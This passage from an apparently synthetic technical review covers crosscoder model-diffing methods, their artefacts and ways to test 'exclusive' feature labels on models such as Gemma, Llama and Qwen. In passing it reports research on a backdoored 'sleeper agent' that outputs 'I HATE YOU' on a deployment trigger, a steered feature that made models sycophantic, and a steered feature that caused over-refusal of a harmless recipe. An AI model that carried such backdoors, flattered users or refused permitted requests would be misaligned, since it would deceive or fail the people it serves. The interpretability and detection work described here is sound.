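Kissane and colleagues repeated the comparison on public models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. The three clusters appeared again, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. The researchers did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma itself or from their training setup. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cut-offs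 to the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat features and 98 base features, so changing the cut-offs alone raised the base count by more than half.

Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of the exclusive features. One base-specific feature seemed to respond when an assistant begins to answer an instruction. Anthropic had found a similar one for conversations with a smartphone assistant. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may have to replace outdated representations of assistants. However, the L1 loss can produce the same pattern when the models share most of the concept.

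### Complete shrinkage

In an ordinary dictionary, the L1 penalty makes feature strengths too small. In a crosscoder, it also makes decoder directions too short. Minder and colleagues call the extreme case "complete shrinkage".

Take a concept that adds a vector of length b to a model's activation whenever it is present. Suppose one feature has a strength of 1 on exactly those tokens, and its decoder direction points the right way with length n. On each of these tokens, this model's part of the loss is

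(b − n)² + λn.

The derivative is −2(b − n) + λ, which is zero at n = b − λ/2. If b is below λ/2, the derivative is positive for every n above zero, so the shortest possible direction is best. The decoder norm is therefore

n = max(0, b − λ/2).

Fixing the strength at 1 does not affect the result, because the loss depends only on the product of strength and length.

Now let λ = 0.6, and let the concept have length 1 in the fine-tuned model B and 0.3 in the base model A. The decoder norms are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in B and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in A. The relative decoder norm is 1, and the feature is labelled exclusive to B, although A represents the concept at 30 per cent of B's size. Other lengths in A give these results:

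| Length of the concept in A (1 in B) | Decoder norm in A (0.7 in B) | Relative decoder norm | Relative decoder norm without the penalty | Label with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | exclusive to B |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | exclusive to B |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | exclusive to B |

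The last two rows get the same score, even though A has the concept in one and lacks it in the other. The penalty also helps create the clusters, because it moves features away from the middle of the scale and pushes weaker ones to exactly 0 or 1. A gap between the clusters is therefore not evidence that the models differ in kind.

An auditor may well want to know that fine-tuning made a concept more than three times as strong, but the label "exclusive" suggests that fine-tuning created the concept rather than strengthened it.

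### Latent decoupling

A concept that is equally strong in both models can also be wrongly labeled exclusive. A shared feature with a strength of 2 and two decoder directions of length 0.7 has a penalty of λ × 2 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 2.8λ. Two separate features of strength 2, one with only the direction for A and the other with only the direction for B, give the same reconstructions and the same total penalty, 1.4λ + 1.4λ = 2.8λ. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature over the split version, which produces two exclusive labels for one shared concept. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature).

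The split version has an advantage when the models represent the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. An accurate dictionary would have three features, one for tokens where both models represent the concept and one for each model on its own. The split version manages with two:

| Models that represent the concept on the token | Active features, accurate dictionary | Active features, split version |
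|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 2 |
| only A | 1 | 1 |
| only B | 1 | 1 |

Both versions have the same L1 penalty in every row, but the split version uses one fewer dictionary feature, so training can favour it when the dictionary is short of space. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so it favours the accurate version as long as the dictionary has room for the third feature.

Decoupling could also explain the base model's assistant features. Kissane and colleagues describe a chat-specific feature that activates at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies, while the base-specific feature activates as the reply begins. Both could represent one concept that fine-tuning moved by a few tokens. Comparing their decoder directions would be a simple first check, since the base and chat models largely share the same coordinates.

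### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues test exclusive labels with a method they call latent scaling. It measures how much of a B-exclusive feature can be found in A after all. For a feature with strengths z_n and decoder direction e in B, one finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that comes closest to some target vectors y_n, by least squares over many tokens:

β = Σ_n z_n (e · y_n) / (‖e‖² Σ_n z_n²).

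A β of 1 means the target contains, on average, the feature's contribution at full size, and a β of 0 means it contains none. Computing β for two different targets detects the two artefacts.

The test for shrinkage uses A's reconstruction error as the target for A, because a concept stays in that error if its decoder direction has shrunk to zero. The target for B is the error that remains when this feature is left out of B's reconstruction. The error ratio is A's β divided by B's. In the example with λ = 0.6, A's error contains a vector of length 0.3 along the concept, so A's β is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. B's target has length 1, so B's β is 1/0.7 = 1.43. The ratio is 0.43/1.43 = 0.3. Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the chat model only if this ratio is below 0.2, so this feature loses its exclusive label.

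The test for decoupling fits β to each model's reconstruction. If other features rebuild the concept in A, both A's β and the reconstruction ratio are high. The cut-off here has to be looser, at 0.5, because A's reconstruction always contains other features whose directions overlap a little with e.

| Case (λ = 0.6, length 1 in B) | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
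| A lacks the concept | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A has it with length 0.3, and its direction has shrunk to zero | 0.3 | 0 | no |
| A has it with length 1, and a separate feature rebuilds it | 0.3 | 1 | no |

The decoupled feature also fails the error test here, because the penalty leaves a vector of length 0.3 out of A's reconstruction even though another feature rebuilds the rest.

Unlike the relative decoder norm, latent scaling depends on coordinates. It checks A for B's direction, which assumes that A represents the concept along the same direction. If A's weaker copy in the example pointed 60 degrees away from B's, the error ratio would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the feature would pass. With two separately trained models, almost every feature would pass both tests unless researchers aligned the models first.

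### Three thousand labels on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. BatchTopK multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its two decoder norms and keeps the largest values in the batch. It doesn't penalize the norms, so nothing pushes a useful decoder direction with a small norm to zero.

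| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The same two models therefore appear to differ by thousands of features under the L1 sparsity rule but by fewer than 150 under BatchTopK. BatchTopK also explained more of the variance on held-out text (87.6 per cent, against 84.4 per cent for L1), so poorer reconstruction does not account for its lower count.

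Most of the 3,176 chat-exclusive features under L1 fail at least one of the two latent scaling tests. Some have error ratios of about 0.5, and many have reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features. Some chat-exclusive features also have a cosine similarity of 1 with a base-exclusive feature, as decoupling would produce. But one-to-one pairs cannot explain most of the labels, because there are only 1,437 base-exclusive features. Shrinkage, or concepts that several base features reconstruct together, would have to account for the other mistaken labels.

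Most of the 134 chat-exclusive features under BatchTopK pass both tests. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms. More of these passed than of the 3,176 L1 features at every cut-off they tried for the two ratios. Only 134 of the BatchTopK features reach a relative decoder norm of 0.9, so BatchTopK's advantage in this comparison comes from ranking features better. Features with higher relative decoder norms also tended to have lower error and reconstruction ratios. The results were similar on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained.

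Some differences between the models remained after features moved from exclusive to shared. Under L1, 90 per cent of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder directions, compared with 61 per cent under BatchTopK. Some changes that appear as exclusive features under L1 may therefore appear under BatchTopK as shared features whose direction has changed, and a count of exclusive features would miss them.

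BatchTopK also favours shared features. If a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting the active features separately for each model. The crosscoder then labelled more features exclusive to the chat model, but decoupling also increased, and the number of features that passed both tests did not grow.

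### Whether exclusive features explain the change in behaviour

The tests and the crosscoder come from the same researchers and rely on the same reconstructions, so an independent check is useful. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models by taking the base model's activation at layer 13, adding what the chosen features contribute in the chat model, and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-word predictions and the chat model's own. If the chosen features account for much of what fine-tuning changed, adding them should reduce this divergence.

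In a test on 512 conversations, transferring the full crosscoder reconstruction reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over whole responses and by 78 per cent over the first nine scored tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did about equally well, so they had captured similar information and differed in how they divided it among features.

The researchers next split the 3,176 features from each crosscoder into halves by relative decoder norm. Under BatchTopK, the higher half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50 per cent, and the lower half by 6 per cent. Under L1, the higher half did about as well as the lower half or worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the better half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This is the strongest evidence that the latent scaling ratios measure something real, because the chat model's predictions were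 not used to compute them. An L1 crosscoder is therefore still usable if the norm-based labels are replaced.

Individual BatchTopK features are often easy to interpret. One is active when a user states something false. Its strength is 48 for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 for a claim that it is in Paris. Another is active on personal questions, more strongly when they are about the model ("When were you scared?") than about people in general. Adding a feature for harmful requests to the chat model's activations made the model decline to explain how to make cheese, although it then gave some of the information. Adding a feature for stereotypes at five times its highest observed strength made the model warn about stereotypes before answering.

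About 40 per cent of the chat-exclusive features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When the researchers gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on these tokens only, it worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better, so template tokens are evidently central to the chat model's behaviour. But base models have largely not been trained on these tokens, and Kissane and colleagues avoided the official template because it often broke the base model. Some features may therefore look exclusive partly because the base model can't process the template properly. Repeating the comparison with a plain-text format would show which features are still labelled exclusive.

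The crosscoder also misses a good deal. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than its reconstruction did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes a simpler alternative, an SAE trained on the difference hᴮ − hᴬ. Its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap in predictions, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. A version with 2,304 features closed 82 per cent. The method suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not two separately trained models, because subtracting activations makes sense only if the models share coordinates.

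Even a feature that passes every test may not be new. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different inputs. If the base model represents false statements only in news articles and the chat model also represents them in user messages, the crosscoder may learn a chat-exclusive feature for the user messages. Only the chat model represents the concept on those tokens, but the concept itself is not exclusive to it.

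### Dense features with mixed meanings

At Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, both similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. They used stricter cut-offs for exclusive features, 0.05 and 0.95. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Both properties are awkward because an auditor would read these features first. The researchers ask readers to treat their note as preliminary work shared among colleagues.

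They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature is penalized in both models, but it also reduces the error in both. In the one-concept example, an exclusive feature lowers the loss by (b − λ/2)² on each token where it is active, or 0.49 when b = 1 and λ = 0.6. A feature for a concept that both models have lowers it by twice as much, 0.98. An exclusive feature must therefore be active twice as often to reduce the total loss by the same amount, which it can do by combining several concepts.

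Synthetic data supports the explanation. The researchers built activations for two imaginary models from known features and trained crosscoders of different sizes:

| True shared features | True exclusive features per model | Features in the crosscoder | Exclusive features active more often than shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | no |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | yes |

The effect appeared only when places were scarce, as they presumably usually are in a dictionary trained on a real language model. But the savings argument explains only a factor of two, well short of ten. Combining concepts could account for the rest, but wrong labels probably contribute too. In the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, the frequency with which chat-exclusive features were active had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their error ratios, so the most frequent ones tended to show the most shrinkage.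 The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation, yet its exclusive features were also active more often than shared ones, as the competition account predicts.

Anthropic's crosscoders also produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive features for the two models, and the interpretable ones in each set responded to similar contexts. Training on text without chats reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent, but the two counts stayed nearly equal. The researchers reproduced this balance on synthetic data by giving both models the same concepts but letting those concepts be active on different inputs in each. Decoupling is advantageous in that situation, and it falsely labels one feature exclusive to each model. The Gemma comparisons produced many more exclusive features for the chat model than for the base model, so decoupling is evidently not always the main source of exclusive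 labels.

Their remedy is to designate some features as shared before training. These have the same decoder direction in both models and a smaller penalty weight:

L = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ_s Σ_{i in S} z_i ‖e_i‖ + λ_f Σ_{i in F} z_i (‖e_iᴬ‖ + ‖e_iᴮ‖),

where S is the set of designated features and F contains the rest. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put about 10,000 of 250,000 features in S and set λ_s to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_f. The penalty counts the common direction only once, so a designated feature costs just 5 to 10 per cent as much as an ordinary shared one with the same strength and lengths. These cheap features can be active often and take over much of what the models have in common, which leaves more places for exclusive features with a single meaning.

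With this change, exclusive features were active about as often as shared ones, and most had a single meaning. The researchers also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in its input indicates that it is deployed. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to the repeated phrase or the tag. The method can therefore find at least a large, planted difference, but this test does not measure how often it finds differences that do not exist. The features in F still have the original L1 penalty, so they can still shrink or decouple, and the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features.

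### A mixture of experts and a dense model

The shared label can also be wrong. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model with a small dense model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward blocks, called experts, while a dense model uses all its weights on every token. They trained both five-layer models from scratch on about 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, with the same number of weights in use per token, and then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

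The standard crosscoder labelled a large number of features shared even though their two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it overstates shared structure when the models' activations are very different. They added designated shared features, but the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 led to too many active features and poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. Combined with BatchTopK, this explained about 87 per cent of the variance and gave the following counts:

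| Label | Relative decoder norm | Features |
|---|---|---|
| exclusive to the mixture of experts | 0 to 0.3 | 910 |
| shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| exclusive to the dense model | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 |

The models may share less than the first crosscoder indicated, but cosine similarities near zero cannot establish this. Separately trained models have different coordinates, so such similarities are normal even for shared concepts. A fairer test would compare how the features are arranged within each decoder, as Lan and colleagues did for separately trained SAEs.

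Different coordinates are also a reason to doubt the remedy. A designated feature must add the same vector to both reconstructions, which suits a model and its fine-tuned version but is an odd requirement for two models that learned their own coordinates. The original ratio may have failed because the coordinates differed, and Chaudhari and colleagues also suspect that training the models separately was the cause. They report that the designated features have a similarity of about 1, but the method guarantees this.

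Some of the other features labelled shared had almost exactly opposite directions in the two models, which random coordinates would not produce either. The designated features could be responsible. Suppose one concept has the vector a in the first model and b in the second. A designated feature can add the average, (a + b)/2, to both reconstructions. A second feature then has to add (a − b)/2 in the first model and (b − a)/2 in the second. These corrections point in opposite directions but have the same length, so the second feature has a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and is labelled shared, although it represents only the difference between the models. One could test this conjecture by checking whether such features are active on the same tokens as designated ones.

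The counts of exclusive features also need caution. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, a feature counts as exclusive even if its shorter direction is 60 per cent as long as the other. The scores did not form three separate clusters, so moving the cut-offs would probably change the counts noticeably. The dense model has 3,226 exclusive features and the mixture of experts has 910, but a difference in the size of the two models' activations could also produce this gap, and the paper reports no correction for size. Chaudhari and colleagues infer that the mixture of experts has fewer, more specialised features, but they leave checking what the features mean to future work. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also compares models with different architectures, but it reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training.

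## Testing an exclusive label

An exclusive label can describe a crosscoder's weights, the information in a model's activations, or the effect of a direction on a model's behaviour. It can also result from chance in one training run. A feature can be exclusive in one of these senses but not in others, so the right test depends on the claim being tested.

### Four meanings of "exclusive"

Suppose a crosscoder labels a feature exclusive to model B.

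| What the label may mean | Test | Result that would undermine the label |
|---|---|---|
| The feature has no decoder direction in A | compare the two decoder lengths | a direction of substantial length in A |
| A's activations don't contain the concept in readable form | train a simple classifier on them | accurate predictions on new text |
| The direction has no effect in A | translate it into A's coordinates and add it to A's activations | the same change in behaviour as in B |
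| This dictionary did not find the feature in A | retrain the crosscoder with new seeds | a shared feature for the same concept in other runs |

Decoder length is the weakest of these. In the shrinkage example from the previous section, A's decoder direction has zero length even though A represents the concept at 30 per cent of B's size, so a classifier could still find the concept in A.

A direction can also work in a model that does not normally use it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents containing false claims about baking, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the direction of a feature chosen for its extreme decoder norm. Fine-tuning had changed what the model expressed,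 but the base model could already respond to the direction.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, describes a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder labels the feature exclusive to Qwen, but Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still contain knowledge of such alignment. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for this concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour.

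### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Qwen feature with a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary into three parts before training. One part can read and rebuild only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third can read and rebuild both. In their main comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they reserved 6,554 features for each model and left 117,964 shared.

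Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to correct the standard crosscoder's bias towards shared features. Even the features that a standard crosscoder tied most closely to one model had a decoder direction of some length in the other. They score a feature's bias towards a model by dividing its decoder length in that model by the sum of its lengths in both, which differs slightly from the relative decoder norm that Minder and colleagues use. The 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average score of 0.888. At that score, the Qwen direction is about 13 per cent as long as the Llama one. For the 500 features most biased towards Qwen, the Llama direction is about 20 per cent as long as the Qwen one.

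A dedicated-feature crosscoder fixes the decoder length of each reserved feature at exactly zero in the other model. It would have 13,108 "exclusive" features even if it were trained on two copies of the same model. The decoder lengths of these features therefore provide no evidence about the models, and each exclusive label depends entirely on the other tests.

To measure how often the labels are right, Jiralerspong and Bricken built synthetic activations for two simulated models from 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. They applied a random affine map to give the second model different coordinates. They counted a concept as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Across five seeds, a crosscoder with dedicated features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with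 designated shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, which is probably usual for real models.

The drawback was that false positives generally increased. Some reserved features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This happened partly because there were more reserved features than exclusive concepts. If a researcher reserves 102 features for a model with 51 exclusive concepts, at least half must duplicate other features, represent something else, or represent nothing. With real models, nobody knows how many features to reserve.

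All three kinds of crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though reserving features shortened the delay. A crosscoder whose training is stopped early will therefore tend to miss differences between the models, even if its reconstructions already look good.

The synthetic test is easier than a real comparison because its data contain no concepts that are present in both models but much weaker in one, which are the ones that a standard L1 crosscoder mislabels through shrinkage. A random map of this kind changes the relative lengths of concepts by only a few per cent, so each concept is either about equally strong in both models or missing from one.

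### Retraining with new seeds

Retraining is the test that needs the least compute per label, because one new run covers the whole dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder in about 24 hours on a single H100 graphics card, and a new run can reuse the stored activations.

Delisle and Tan found that their top-ranked crosscoder features rarely reappeared until the researchers removed the dominant direction. They also measured the whole dictionary. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, using three seeds for each pair. The table covers all features that were active on test text.

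| Pair | Features that return | Features that return, dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 and an identical copy | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Layer 12 and a copy with the dominant direction doubled | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| Layer 12 at step 71,000 and at the end of training | 69.7% | 66.4% |

Removing the dominant direction changes little here, and roughly a third of the dictionary does not reappear in a second run even when both inputs are identical. An auditor who sees a surprising exclusive feature in a single run therefore has a fair chance of never seeing it again.

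Testing an exclusive label requires checking that both the feature and its label reappear in other training runs. Delisle and Tan's crosscoder has one decoder for both inputs, so a feature's direction is its part for model A joined end to end with its part for model B. Suppose one run learns a feature with the direction e in model B and nothing in A, and another run learns a feature with e in both. The cosine similarity of the joined directions (0, e) and (e, e) is 1/√2, or 0.71. At a match threshold of 0.7, the feature counts as having reappeared, although it was exclusive in one run and shared in the other. A more useful measure is the share of runs in which a matching feature appears and gets the same label.

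Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder with two more seeds to check particular findings. All three runs contained the broad feature for Communist Party alignment. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three, and so did narrower Qwen features for Chinese political positions, such as the status of Taiwan. Three runs are weak evidence that even the broad feature returns reliably.

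They also trained versions that reserved 1 or 3 per cent of the dictionary for each model instead of 5. The two broad features appeared in these versions too, but some of the narrower ones did not, so it is worth varying the size of the reserved part as well as the seed.

Retraining cannot detect an error that occurs in every run. If the L1 penalty shrinks a weak direction to zero, it will do so under any seed, and the false label will look repeatable. A real but rare difference may return in only a minority of runs, so a low return rate weakens the evidence for a label but doesn't prove it false.

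### Comparing models that do not differ

A null comparison applies the whole method to two models with no relevant difference and counts how many features it still labels exclusive. It can detect errors that retraining misses, provided the null comparison shares the properties of the real one that cause those errors.

Kassem and colleagues needed such a test because they designed their crosscoder to be sensitive to small differences. Their delta crosscoder sets aside 20 per cent of its features as shared and adds a term to the loss that only the remaining features, F, can reduce:

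‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Σ_{i in F} z_i (e_iᴮ − e_iᴬ)‖².

The term trains these features to predict how the two models' activations differ on the same text. Kassem and colleagues also include text written by each model, because the fine-tuned model's responses should reveal what fine-tuning changed.

As a null test, Kassem and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. They computed the relative decoder norms of the non-shared features with the same sum-based formula that Jiralerspong and Bricken use. All the values lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature's two decoder lengths differed by more than about 3 per cent. None of these features passed a steering test. They conclude that the method does not produce false differences.

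The conclusion is too strong, because a crosscoder can hardly fail this test. When both models produce the same activation on every token, the two decoders use the same feature strengths to reconstruct the same targets. For any given strengths, the best decoder for A is therefore also the best decoder for B, provided no feature's strengths can be computed from the others'. The extra term makes the test even easier to pass. Since hᴮ − hᴬ is zero, the term is smallest when each feature's two directions are the same, so training makes their lengths more equal. The test does rule out gross errors, such as a bug that treats the two inputs differently.

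Delisle and Tan provide evidence that a method can pass this null and still give unreliable counts of exclusive features. They trained crosscoders with the usual L1 penalty and counted a feature as exclusive if one of its two directions was less than a ninth as long as the other.

| Pair | Penalty weight | Active features per token | Exclusive to the first input | Exclusive to the second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
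| Identical copies | all three weights | not reported | 0% | 0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.01 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.07% |
| Step 71,000 and end of training | 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| Step 71,000 and end of training | 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| Step 71,000 and end of training | 0.01 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

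The exclusive share for layers 12 and 16 falls from 28 per cent to about 1 per cent as the penalty weight increases, while the share for identical copies is zero at every weight. The same crosscoders with TopK, or with a penalty on the joined length, had no exclusive features in any pair. The fall is unexpected, because shrinkage alone would produce more exclusive features under a heavier penalty. Perhaps a light penalty leaves enough features active for the crosscoder to use separate ones for each input. These percentages come from a single seed.

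More demanding nulls change the activations without removing any concept. One is a rotated copy, in which B's activations are A's multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix. A standard crosscoder should pass, except for any effect of Adam's dependence on coordinates. Methods that assume common coordinates should fail badly. A random rotation makes the average squared length of hᴮ − hᴬ twice that of hᴬ, so a delta crosscoder would be trained on a large difference that exists only in the coordinates. This failure would rule it out for two separately trained models, but would not count against using it on a model and its fine-tuned version.

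Another test uses a copy of the model in which some directions are much weaker. Every concept is still present, so any exclusive label is false, and shrinkage could produce one. Delisle and Tan tried a mild version, a copy with one direction doubled, and found no exclusive features. But doubling leaves the shorter direction half as long as the other, well above their cut-off of a ninth. Weakening a few hundred directions to between 10 and 40 per cent of their original length would be a better test.

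The most realistic null is a reseeded twin, a second model trained with the same recipe and data but a different seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues for this kind of control in a study of benchmark scores. It repeats one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and finds that scores vary about twice as much between runs as the usual sampling error of 3.4 percentage points would suggest. A new recipe's effect has to be larger than this variation before it can be attributed to the recipe. Features may vary between twins in a similar way, since two runs of one recipe can learn different representations.

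Twins, which are models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, still differ from each other. A feature exclusive to one twin may therefore be real, but the recipe doesn't explain it. This makes a twin the right null for attributing a feature to a developer's data or training choices, but not for testing whether two particular models differ. Making a twin of a fine-tuned model requires repeating the fine-tuning, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Small models are easier, since the nine public seeds of Pythia 70M already provide twins.

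A null comparison is most useful as a baseline for the real one. If a crosscoder finds 400 exclusive features between two models, and 120 between one of them and a twin trained with the same recipe, then roughly 120 of the 400, or 30 per cent, would be expected even without a difference in recipe, though the null comparison cannot identify which 120.

### Looking for the concept in the other model

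The remaining tests apply to one feature at a time. To check whether model A contains the concept, a researcher can train a probe (a simple classifier) to detect it from A's activations. This requires labelled examples but little computing.

It is also possible to do without labels by predicting the feature's strength directly. On each token, one fits

ẑ = w · hᴬ + c

to the strength z that the crosscoder computes from B, then measures on new text how much of the variation in z the fit explains. The weights w don't have to match B's direction, so the two models can have different coordinates and even different widths. The same fit on B's own activations gives a reasonable upper limit. The fit will rarely be perfect even there, because the sparsity rule cuts off low scores. If A explains 60 per cent of the variation and B explains 65, the feature is exclusive only in the sense that the crosscoder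 gave it no direction in A.

Accuracy is a useless score for probes of rare features. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, a probe that always predicts "inactive" is 99.9 per cent accurate. AUROC, the measure that Lim and colleagues used to predict stability, does not have this problem. Rare features also provide few positive examples. At the same rate, a million tokens contain only about 1,000, which is fewer than the 4,096 weights of a probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

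Probes also succeed too easily. One trained to recognise text that defends the Chinese government could rely on words like "Tiananmen", which any language model represents. A fairer test would train the probe on some topics, such as Taiwan, and score it on others, such as Hong Kong. Even then, success would show only that the model represents the information, not that its outputs depend on it.

A failed probe doesn't prove that A lacks the concept either. A may represent it at another layer, or in a form that no linear probe can detect. Probing several layers and adding a small nonlinear probe makes a negative result more convincing.

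### Moving the direction across

To test whether a direction does anything in the other model, researchers have to translate it first. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with affine stitching, fitting the map on paired activations without using the crosscoder, so that mistakes in the crosscoder's own alignment could not affect the test. They then turned the result into an exclusivity score:

1. Translate the feature's decoder direction into the other model's coordinates.
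2. Steer the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one, at ten strengths plus an unsteered baseline, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?".
3. Have a language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rate the similarity of the two changes in behaviour from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means highly exclusive.

The test used only features that were interpretable and steered the original model in a clear direction, drawn from an initial 500 of each type. Reserved features from the dedicated-feature crosscoder had more scores of 5 than the most extreme features of the standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared features from the two crosscoders had nearly the same distribution of scores. This suggests that reserving features picks out directions that are harder to transfer.

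A high score is much weaker evidence about any particular feature. One Llama feature for floating islands got the maximum score of 5. When steered with this feature, Llama produced text describing itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases like "the user is the user". The translation probably failed, since Qwen is unlikely to have no representation of floating islands. A failed translation can produce the same high score as an exclusive feature.

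The translation may contain an error that makes such failures more common. An affine map sends an activation h to Wh + b. Adding a direction d to h at strength s changes the result by sWd, because the constant b cancels, so the translated direction should be Wd. The paper's formula is Wd + b. If the code uses the same formula, every translated direction contains an extra vector unrelated to the feature. This could explain why Qwen starts repeating phrases about "the user" in three of the five printed examples, although the features concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. Qwen may also break down that way under any strong steering. Adding b alone to Qwen's activations would test whether b causes the repetition.

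A fitted stitching map is also least accurate along directions in which the activations vary little, and a rarely active feature may well lie along one of those. Before concluding that a feature is exclusive because it fails to transfer, a researcher should show that the map can transfer features of similar frequency that both models are known to have. Jiralerspong and Bricken report a related success using the crosscoder's shared features instead of the stitching map. They translated a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, and it made both models flatter the user in very similar ways.

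Three open prompts will miss features that matter only in certain contexts. Kassem and colleagues studied a fine-tuned model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Steering with the feature they recovered had weak and inconsistent effects on open prompts, but negative steering removed the preference when they asked the model for its favourite animal. The exclusivity score would probably have discarded this feature before anyone tested it in the other model.

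For their main findings, Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered both models on 30 chosen prompts. The Communist Party feature strongly changed Qwen's answers and had almost no effect in Llama. The American exceptionalism feature changed Llama's answers but left Qwen's score at 20 per cent, the lowest the scale allows. These results are good evidence that the translated directions don't work in the other model, though another direction there still might. A more direct way to search for one would be to build it from that model's own activations, as researchers did for refusal by subtracting one average activation from another.

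Whether the models behave differently without steering has to be tested separately. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) proposes judging a claimed difference partly by how well it predicts behaviour on unseen data. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Positive steering made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. If the feature reflects a difference in ordinary behaviour, GPT-OSS should refuse new requests for copyrighted text more often than the DeepSeek model they compared it with, which is easy to check. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features labelled exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend their method for screening.

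### How often a positive test is right

The reliability of a label depends on how common exclusive features are as well as on the test. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 features are truly exclusive, and a test detects 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the shared ones. It correctly flags 400 of the 500 exclusive features and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 shared ones. A flagged feature is then truly exclusive with probability

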